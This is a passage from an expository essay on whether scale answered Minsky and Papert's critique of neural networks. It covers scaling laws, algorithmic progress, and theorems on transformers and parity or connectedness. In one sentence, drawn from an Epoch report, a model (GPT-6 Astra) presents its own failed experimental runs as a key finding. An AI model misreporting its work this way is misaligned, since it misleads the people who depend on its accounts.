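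Liu's verdict is clearly right about sampling noise and toy problems, since networks with billions of parameters now learn from samples of text and do useful work. The prediction about gradient descent is harder to settle because it exempts low-order problems. Order is defined for yes-or-no questions about a fixed set of points, and there is no obvious way to calculate it for translation or conversation. A defender could say after each success that the task must have been of low order, but that would make the prediction untestable. As for specialisation, a transformer repeats the same kind of layer throughout, which counts against any claim that engineers have to design many different networks. Training could still make parts of a uniform network specialise.

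The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou has more sympathy for Minsky and Papert. In the *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, written after Minsky's death, Bottou (2017) writes that he came to think that whether the book killed perceptron research is "the wrong question". He would rather know what Minsky and Papert understood that network research lacked in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and that deep learning probably lacks too.

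In an earlier talk, *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015), Bottou points to two possible reasons. The first is the difference between a machine and an algorithm, with the perceptron classed as a machine. The second is building on other people's work. A programmer can call a routine someone else wrote, whereas a 1960s perceptron had to learn each task from scratch. In a summary of the talk last revised in 2022, Bottou describes the second theme as "anticipating foundation models", which are large networks that one team trains on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks.

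## What is the argument that scale answered the critics?

Many researchers now think that events have refuted Papert's 1988 warning about scaling, because networks got better as engineers made them bigger. Their argument has four premises:

- Critics predicted that networks would fail as problems grew.
- Instead, error fell at a predictable rate as engineers added parameters, data and computation.
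- Abilities that critics thought would need other machinery, such as explicit rules, appeared in the larger networks.
- The cause was scale, and not new machinery.

If all four are true, the old limits were mostly due to size and cost. The theorems about perceptrons are separate because they hold at any size.

### Sutton and Branwen

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes the program. Sutton thought this keeps happening because computation gets exponentially cheaper. Researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, but far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

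One of Sutton's examples is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes with deep networks.

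These examples support general methods more than they support connectionism. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, and the winning speech systems used hidden Markov models, which are not neural networks. The examples do count against Minsky and Papert's view that significant learning requires significant prior structure. But modern vision networks still have some prior structure, though much less than the older vision programs had. Sutton noted that they keep convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

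In *The scaling hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) made the case for networks in particular. Branwen was responding to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text from the Internet, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input. Nobody had designed it to learn this way. Its ability to learn from so few examples bears directly on Carruthers's remark about one-shot learning.

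Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have found a design that scales well, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributes to the company DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind, and scale then improves each part.

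Branwen's explanation is that networks are "lazy". A small network with little data relies on memorised fragments and superficial cues. With enough varied data, memorising becomes harder than learning the general method. For example, there are 8.1 billion ways to add one five-digit number to another, so a network with a limited number of parameters does better to learn addition than to store a table of answers. Branwen presents this as a suggestion, and admits to knowing of no quantitative prediction of when such abilities would appear.

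The view has gained supporters since. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reprints part of an essay by Samuel Albanie, who compares accepting it to a religious conversion. He writes that many senior engineers had to be shocked by what scale did in a field they knew well, and that for many this happened in 2025.

### From ImageNet to scaling laws

The third period of network research began in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet trained on two consumer graphics cards with a list price of about $500 each, according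 to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It used some newer techniques, such as randomly switching off units during training, but its main design, convolution, dated from the 1980s. The result therefore suggested that earlier networks had mostly lacked data and computation.

One victory says little about what the next increase in size will bring. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that their error followed simple curves, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. GPT-3 and its smaller versions fitted this one:

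error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. Every tenfold increase in C lowers the error by about 10%. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives an error of 1.73.

The 2020 work encouraged engineers to use most of any extra computation for more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same amount of computation.

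Hoffmann and colleagues described the error with this formula:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from fitting the formula to many training runs. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. The error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

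The published numbers were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart, and found that the published formula did not fit them. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published figures were too heavily rounded. The corrected formula is:

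error = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, N^0.3478 is about 1,350 and D^0.3658 is about 5,863. The two terms are therefore 0.357 and 0.356, and the total is 2.53.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Cost of too few parameters | Cost of too little data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
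| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |

An error of 2.53 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%. At 2.13 the probability is about 12%, and at the floor of 1.82 it would be about 16%. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten takes about 100 times the computation. The first such step in the table lowers the error by 0.40, and the next lowers it by less than half as much. Adding parameters alone soon stops helping, and with 20 billion tokens, no number of parameters would bring the error below 2.17.

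The formula summarizes experiments, and nobody has proved that it must hold. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of B at 1,293, more than half its estimated value. Two years later, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the Chinchilla method as widely used. Better formulas may exist, and *Skaling* (2026) tests one in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the network. On one collection of training runs, this formula cut the prediction error by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for larger datasets, but it hardly helped with the most distant predictions. The exact curve is therefore uncertain, but there is strong evidence that error falls smoothly with scale, which is the opposite of Minsky and Papert's experience with perceptron projects.

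### What a falling average leaves open

The critics made predictions about abilities, not about average error on Internet text, and the two are only loosely related.

In an example from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, one model always gets the pronoun right in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", and another picks "he" or "she" at random. Guessing adds one bit, the information in one fair coin toss, to the second model's prediction error, or about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. A reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it hardly changes the average error.

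Branwen uses this to argue that the last small improvements are the most valuable. Learning letter frequencies takes a model from 8 bits per character to about 5, and learning to spell takes it to between 3 and 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2. People manage about 0.7, and Branwen thinks closing the remaining gap requires most of what we would call reasoning, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story.

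The same arithmetic weakens the argument from scale. If an ability is worth 0.014 bits or less, the average can keep falling for a long time without that ability appearing. A scaling law predicts the total, but not which abilities will account for it. Branwen saw the difficulty and called the idea "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". A model that predicted text perfectly would have to reason, but training may not produce such a model. It might require more text than exists, or the network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason.

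An ability can also seem to appear suddenly when the underlying improvement is gradual. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 95%, it solves 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps came from such all-or-nothing scoring. If they are right, the jumps are less mysterious, but forecasting an ability still requires measuring it directly.

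### What networks could do by late 2026

The strongest direct evidence comes from mathematics. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension in October 2026. The proof was ready on October 18, and by the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on October 26. The result implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before.

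Earlier that month, OpenAI had also published results on hundreds of open problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, of which the model had solved 63% completely and another 27% in special cases. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. However, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing worth publishing on roughly nine out of ten.

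The old charge that networks could not master rules is hard to reconcile with long proofs that a computer has checked line by line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports near-perfect scores for that model on some of the hardest tests of reasoning: 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

Models still fall short on some ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades them as it would grade an employee. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

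Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained in *We tried to automate Epoch*, after an earlier round, that a score of 65% means a failed task that a person would have to check and repair, not that a model can do 65% of the work. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put in too much information, while a human designer drew a clean, simple chart.

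Other measurements show the same unevenness:

- The Remote Labor Index counts how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project as well as a paid professional. The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it had risen to 15.8%.
- Epoch's index has separate scores for different fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 has 167.
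- After testing Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work, with important areas where it falls well behind.

These shortfalls are poor evidence for a theoretical limit. The freelance rate grew sixfold, and Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. But the shortfalls make it unsafe to infer one ability from another. Someone who knew only the mathematics results would probably not have guessed that a model would misread its own faulty experiment.

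### Was scale the cause?

The premise about causes is the weakest of the four. Between 2012 and 2026, networks grew enormously, but researchers also changed their design and training. To separate the effects, researchers can enlarge an old design.

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, scaled up plain multilayer networks, which have no built-in information about which points of an image are neighbours. After training on millions of photographs, the networks reached about 95% on CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories of small images, so scale made up for most of the missing structure on that test. On ImageNet they reached only 58%, far below convolutional networks and transformers.

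Recurrent networks are the more important comparison for language, since they were the standard choice before the transformer. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asserts that they "probably would've worked" too, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency, but it cites no experiment that settles the point. Kaplan and colleagues had compared transformers with LSTMs, the most common kind of recurrent network. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well, but further in they stopped improving, while the transformers continued to benefit from the earlier text. Later work suggests that recurrence itself was not the obstacle. In *xLSTM*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) got results comparable to those of transformers at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, but they had to redesign the LSTM's memory to do it.

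*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. It estimates that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Growth in computation mattered more, accounting for 60% to 95% of the improvement. This is the best evidence for the causal premise, though the wide ranges reflect noisy data.

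Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then examined where the algorithmic gains came from. The earlier estimates implied that training had become 22,000 times more efficient over the period. By removing individual innovations from small models, they could explain a factor of less than ten, and the innovations they had not tested added another factor of less than ten. Most of the remainder came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. This change helps more as computation increases, because error falls faster for transformers than for LSTMs. Including it, they could account for a factor of 6,930.

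Therefore, no fixed percentage of progress can be credited to scale. Choosing a transformer would have made little difference at the size of a 1990s network, but at today's sizes an LSTM would need thousands of times more computation to match one, if it could match it at all. Branwen's remark about recurrent networks may be true in principle, but an efficiency gap that large determines what anyone can build.

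The benefits of scale also depend on the training objective and the data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training a model to taking a picture with a telescope, which requires a real image to capture and little noise in the instrument. For a network, the objective must keep rewarding a better account of the data, and the data must be almost endlessly complex but still learnable. A network that has learned the four cases of XOR gains nothing from another billion parameters. Rothschild similarly argues that faster hardware and larger datasets would have helped little if researchers had not seen how to turn language, image generation and games into problems with graded, corrective feedback. In language modelling this is simple because the next word of any text serves as the right answer.

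Reinforcement learning after this first stage of training, called pre-training, further complicates the argument from scale. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using this method on a pre-trained model without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to over 70%. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the gain came from a different kind of training and the additional computation it used.

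Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out ones already acquired in pre-training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made good solutions more frequent, at least in models much weaker than those of 2026. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The newsletter Latent Space describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning that it passes information through some of the same layers more than once. If that is right, the design of the networks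 is still changing, as well as their training.

Whether the causal premise is true depends on what "new machinery" means. If it means any new design or training method, the premise is false, since transformers and reinforcement learning after pre-training both made a large difference. But critics such as Carruthers thought that networks of this general kind could not produce structured thought, and that a symbolic system would have to supply it. If "new machinery" means such a system, the premise is largely right, since the networks that now write proofs still consist of simple units with learned weights, although many can also call on ordinary programs as tools.

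### Data and the doubts of Sutskever and Sutton

Even people who did much to establish the argument from scale now doubt that further scaling will be enough. In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever predicted the end of pre-training as researchers knew it, because computers keep improving while "we have but one internet".

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that, with 300 trillion tokens, limited data would add only 0.011 to the average error, so even an infinite supply would hardly lower it. But this prediction assumes 600 times more data than the largest runs behind the formula used, and the original fit gives a figure about three times as high. A difference of 0.01 in average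 error could also hide important differences, for the same reason as in the example of Janelle's pronoun.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by reusing it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as having new text, but that further repetition helped less and less. Models can also generate their own training data. In reinforcement learning, every attempt at a problem is new data, and a checker can sort the good attempts from the bad.

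Sutskever also questions how much models learn from their data. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. He thought that models generalise dramatically worse than people, who need far fewer examples, and he was puzzled that models did so well on tests but had so little economic effect. His example was a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when somebody points out the second. The results of 2026 make it hard to argue that progress has stalled, but Epoch's findings resemble the gap he described.

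Sutton has a different criticism. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", he said, meaning learning from examples that come with the right answers. Rothschild replies that learners need a signal that shows how far off they were, not answers attached in advance, and that animals may be able to produce such signals themselves.

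Neither Sutskever nor Sutton wants to return to hand-written rules. Sutton complains that language models contain too much human knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of the symbolic critics' objection to networks. AlphaGo Zero's results support his view. In 2017, after learning only by playing against itself, it won all 100 games against an earlier version that had started from human games. But a program can score a finished game of Go or check a proof in Lean, while it is much harder to write one that checks whether a chart is cluttered.

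## Do parity and connectedness still limit today's networks?

The theorems of 1969 concern devices with one trained layer, but a current transformer has dozens. Theorists have therefore asked whether any setting of a transformer's weights can do the same two tasks, and whether training finds such a setting. Parity is easy for a transformer to compute, but it can be extremely hard to learn from examples when the relevant inputs are unknown. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot compute connectedness for arbitrarily large inputs. Even at sizes it can handle, training often finds a shortcut instead.

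### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare transformers with threshold circuits, which consist of layers of units like the perceptron's output unit. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists consider families with one circuit for each length *n*. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with the same number of layers for every *n* and a number of units that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Parity is in TC0, because Minsky and Papert's 1967 network computes it with two layers and *n* + 1 units.

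A transformer layer compares positions by multiplying short lists of numbers, turns the results into weights, adds up to *n* weighted terms and divides by the sum of the weights. Threshold circuits can do each of these operations in a constant number of layers if the number of bits per number is proportional to log *n*. If one transformer layer takes *c* circuit layers, 80 take 80 × *c*, however long the input is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore solve only problems in TC0. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extended this result to networks whose width grows as a power of *n*, so adding units to each layer is not enough to solve problems outside TC0.

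For graphs, the connectedness task is to decide whether a path joins two given points. A program can do this with only enough memory to keep track of a fixed number of positions. Minsky and Papert's boundary-tracing program did it for figures on a grid, and Omer Reingold later proved that it is possible for every graph whose edges run both ways. The problems solvable with so little memory form a class called L. Connectedness is among the hardest problems in L, because very simple circuits can translate any other problem in the class into it. If TC0 contained connectedness, it would therefore contain all of L. The standard conjecture is that TC0 does not contain all of L, in which case no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide connectedness for graphs of every size.

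Unlike the 1969 proofs, this result depends on a conjecture, but it covers far more networks because it allows any fixed number of trained layers. It applies to graphs in general, and figures on a grid might be an easier special case.

### How large a graph a given depth can handle

In practice, a network only has to handle graphs up to some size. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how large a graph a given number of layers can manage, using a method that doubles the length of the paths it covers:

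- Start with a table of the pairs of points that an edge joins.
- Mark a pair (*i*, *j*) if some point *k* exists for which (*i*, *k*) and (*k*, *j*) are both already in the table. The table now covers paths of up to two edges.
- Repeat the last step, which extends the table to paths of four edges, then eight, and so on.

Each doubling takes two transformer layers, one to check every triple of points and one to update the table. Another 18 layers prepare the input and read off the answer. After rounding, a network with *d* layers can handle any graph with up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a billion for 80. The network can reuse the same two layers for every doubling, so it needs only 20 different layers however deep it is.

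This construction requires a very long input. For a graph with *n* points, the network needs *n*² positions for the table and another *n*³ blank positions as working space. That is more than a billion positions for 1,024 points and about 10^27 for a billion points. By the formula, 80 layers are deep enough for a huge graph, but no computer could process an input that long.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found a construction that reads the graph as a list of edges. They proved that a transformer can simulate many small computers that exchange messages in rounds, using about one layer per round. The number of layers needed then grows as the logarithm of the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected points. They also showed that much shallower networks of this kind would contradict another conjecture, about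 telling one large cycle from two cycles half its size. This problem resembles Minsky and Papert's three-bar figures, because every small part looks the same in both cases.

On a task related to parity, adding layers to a transformer helps far more than widening it. Merrill and Sabharwal tested how well transformers track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, a task with 60 possible orders, compared with two states for parity. They trained the transformers on 100 million sequences and measured the longest sequence that each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. In their fitted formulas, doubling that length takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles. At a width of 512, the formulas give a length of about 23 shuffles with 6 layers and about 313 with 24. To get the same improvement from width alone, the network would have to be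 hundreds of trillions of units wide, if the formula held that far.

### Getting more steps from chain of thought

Chain of thought adds sequential steps without adding layers. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 40,000 layers of computation in sequence. The TC0 theorem does not cover this, because the number of steps is no longer fixed.

The chain has to grow fast enough with the size of the problem, *n*. If it grows only as log *n*, the model can still solve only problems in TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal explain. If it can grow as a power of *n*, a transformer can carry out any algorithm whose running time grows as a power of *n*, including algorithms for connectivity.

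Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough for depth-first search if the model writes down each point it visits. Depth-first search follows edges to new points until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. One part of the second layer gives a high score to every unvisited neighbour of the current point. Another part gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived, so the model backs up only when no unvisited neighbour is left. A single layer would need a width and numerical precision that together grow as the square of the number of points, while for two layers they grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

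More layers let the model look further ahead before each move. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, a network with *k* layers can check whether a neighbouring point leads to the target within 2^(*k* − 3) further steps, which is 1 step for 3 layers and 128 for 10.

Chain of thought therefore works around the limit with extra steps but doesn't remove it. A depth-first search of a graph with 1,024 points can take up to 2,046 moves, and the model has to write out each one. This is acceptable for many purposes, and an ordinary program also has to visit the points one by one. But a model that must answer immediately is still limited to the computation its layers can do.

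Many short chains of thought do not replace one long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) considered a majority vote over independent chains of some fixed length. If TC0 does not contain L, the vote is hardly better than a coin toss on large connectivity problems, even when the number of chains grows as a power of the graph's size. They also analysed a simplified model, which assumes that transformers search a graph by looking up the neighbours of one point at each step. The graph consists of two separate paths of equal length, and the task is to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given start. With paths of 20 edges, 19 lookups are enough, but 9 or fewer give exactly 50% accuracy. In experiments on other graphs, both a small transformer and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model needed many more chains to make up for a small cut in their length.

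### Parity needs two layers

Theorists established the minimum number of layers a transformer needs to compute parity only in 2026. Michael Hahn had shown in 2020 that a simplified transformer, in which each position reads from only one other position, cannot compute parity with any fixed number of layers. Real transformers take weighted averages over many positions, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed one that computes parity with two layers.

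Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a transformer needs more than one layer to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all possible inputs. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is *n*, the number of bits in the input. In a one-layer transformer, the answer depends on a fixed number of weighted sums, however long the input is. They showed that the average sensitivity of such a network grows no faster than the square root of *n*, apart from logarithmic factors. They did this using polynomials whose sign gives the answer, much as Minsky and Papert did.

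The two-layer networks for parity rely on features that are unusual in practice, such as giving each position the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues found a four-layer construction without these features. Current transformers are much deeper than that, so they are deep enough to compute parity, but learning it is difficult.

### Why examples reveal so little about parity

Learning theorists study a version of parity in which only some of the inputs matter. The learner sees random strings of *n* bits, each labelled with the parity of *k* relevant bits, and has to find which bits are relevant. If five of 100 bits are relevant, there are 75,287,520 possible sets of relevant bits.

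Finding most of the right bits does not improve a network's accuracy. A network that outputs the parity of four of the five bits is right on only half of all inputs, because the fifth bit reverses the right answer half the time. A network that has found none of the five is also right on half. In general, the parities of any two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero.

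This gives gradient descent almost no signal. When training minimises squared error, the labels affect the slope for a weight only through their correlation with that weight's effect on the output. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so no function can correlate strongly with many of them. If a function's values lie between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. Averaged over 75 million sets, the squared correlation is at most 1 in 75 million, so the typical correlation is at most about 1 in 8,700. An average over *B* examples has a chance error of about 1/√*B*, so it would take about 75 million examples to make the signal as large as the noise. With 50 relevant bits among 100, the typical correlation is at most about 1 in 300 trillion.

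The statistical query lower bound turns this into a theorem about a whole class of methods. A statistical query learner receives no individual examples, only the averages of functions it chooses over the data, each with some error. If the error can be as large as 0.1, a query gives information only about sets whose correlation with the chosen function is at least 0.1. There are at most 100 such sets, because the squared correlations add up to at most 1. Finding the right set among 75 million therefore takes about 750,000 queries in the worst case. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general bound, which is that the number of queries grows at least as fast as *n*^*k* for a fixed level of error. A sixth relevant bit would raise the number of candidate sets to about 1.2 billion.

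Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so after 40 examples the right set is almost certainly the only one left. The difficulty is finding it without checking every set. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can do this. It has one unknown for each bit, equal to 1 if the bit is relevant and 0 if it is not. An example in which only the first and third bits are on and the label is 1 gives the equation "unknown 1 + unknown 3 is odd". Slightly more than 100 examples usually determine all 100 unknowns, and solving the equations takes on the order of a million simple operations. The method works because it combines individual examples, which a learner that sees only averages cannot do.

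Gaussian elimination fails if some of the labels are wrong. Theorists believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, and some cryptographic schemes depend on this being true. Without such errors, the limit applies only to certain ways of learning. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that neural networks trained by gradient descent can in principle learn parity in polynomial time if they process individual examples in the right way. That requires a network designed for the purpose, and ordinary training uses something much closer to noisy averages over many examples.

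Experiments with small networks come close to the lower bound. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, from ordinary ones with one hidden layer to unusual designs with a single unit, on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. Every kind learned the task within 100,000 steps in at least some runs, and the number of steps grew roughly as the bound predicts. The error hardly moved for most of the training, then dropped suddenly. No run succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the networks were guessing at random. Their analysis shows that training was gradually strengthening the weights on the relevant bits long before the error fell.

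Papert's 1988 predictions about parity were largely right. Gradient descent can learn parity when few bits matter, but it soon fails as their number grows because sampling noise hides the signal. Scale helps very little, since each extra relevant bit multiplies the training required. But hidden parity is an extreme case, because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve predictions at all. By contrast, a language model that has learned only spelling predicts text better than one that has learned nothing.

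### Learning parity one step at a time

Parity becomes much easier to learn when the training data include intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki split the task into parities of two bits. With 32 relevant bits, the first 16 steps each combine two of the bits, the next eight combine those results in pairs, and so on up to the final answer. Each step has relatively few pairs to choose from. With five relevant bits among 100, four steps are enough. The first has 4,950 possible pairs, and each later step has slightly more because it can also use earlier results. That makes about 20,000 candidates in total, compared with 75 million possible sets of five bits.

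Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn such a chain in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct earlier results at each step. The right pair predicts its step perfectly, and with enough examples it stands out clearly from all the wrong pairs. They also trained such networks on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With 32 relevant bits, the network that saw only final answers never did better than guessing. Another network also received feedback on the steps but had to build on its own earlier results. It improved on the steps but never got the answer right. Networks did solve the task when training supplied the correct earlier results, or when a filter held back the later steps until the earlier ones carried useful information.

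However, whoever writes the steps must already know which bits matter, so the training data contain most of what the network would otherwise have to discover. Chain of thought gives the network more computation, and worked examples of it also show the network what to compute. Extra room for steps provides only the added computation, while the benefit that matters for parity comes from the examples.

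Correct steps are not always enough either. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, studied training data from two sources that reach the same answers by different steps. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that learning from the mixture can be hard even when learning from either source alone is easy. This can be true even if the learner knows which source wrote each solution. The learner can then train one model per source, but may be unable to tell which model to trust on a new question. A learner that can choose which source to ask for more solutions avoids the problem.

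### Globality and order

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed the globality degree as a measure of which tasks transformers can learn from examples. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must look at together to find a noticeable correlation with the answer. The learner is also given the total count of each kind of token, because a transformer can easily compute it. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance exactly when the globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

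This resembles Minsky and Papert's order, which is also the number of points that something must examine at once. But order measures what a single weighted vote needs to be right on every possible input, while globality measures what a learner needs to get started on the inputs it usually sees. The two can differ widely:

| Task | Order | Globality degree |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all *n* bits | *n* | Minimal, since the count of ones gives the answer |
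| Parity of *k* hidden bits, at most half of all | *k* | *k* |
| One cycle of 2*n* points or two cycles of *n* | At least *n* edges | At least *n* |
| Connectivity in typical random graphs | High, because every graph counts | Low, because points with many edges are usually connected |

The two measures are also linked mathematically. Suppose that yes and no are equally common answers, and that a weighted vote of detectors is always right. At least one detector must then correlate with the answer, because otherwise the weighted total could not. In a task of low order, some small group of points therefore always correlates with the answer, although the correlation may be too faint for a learner to notice. In the cycle task, any *n* − 1 edges look the same whether there is one cycle or two, so both measures are at least *n*.

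Abbe and colleagues tested the cycle task on transformers similar to GPT-2. Training time rose roughly exponentially with the size of the cycles. A model with 10 million parameters did not learn to distinguish one cycle of 14 points from two cycles of seven within 100,000 training steps, and training time rose just as steeply for larger models. Abbe and colleagues also proved that, for a variant with three cycles, training fails as the graphs grow, given certain assumptions about the network and its starting weights. This result still holds if the model writes intermediate steps but gets no feedback on them.

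The globality degree falls sharply when the model writes out intermediate steps. If it writes the parity of the bits so far, each step depends on only two earlier tokens, so the degree is 2. For the cycle task, writing out a search around the cycle lowers the degree to 3, and the models then learned the task easily. Globality can be applied to each written step in turn, whereas Minsky and Papert could not extend order beyond a single vote. The general rule is still a conjecture, however, and has been proved only for a special case.

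### Which training data produce a real algorithm

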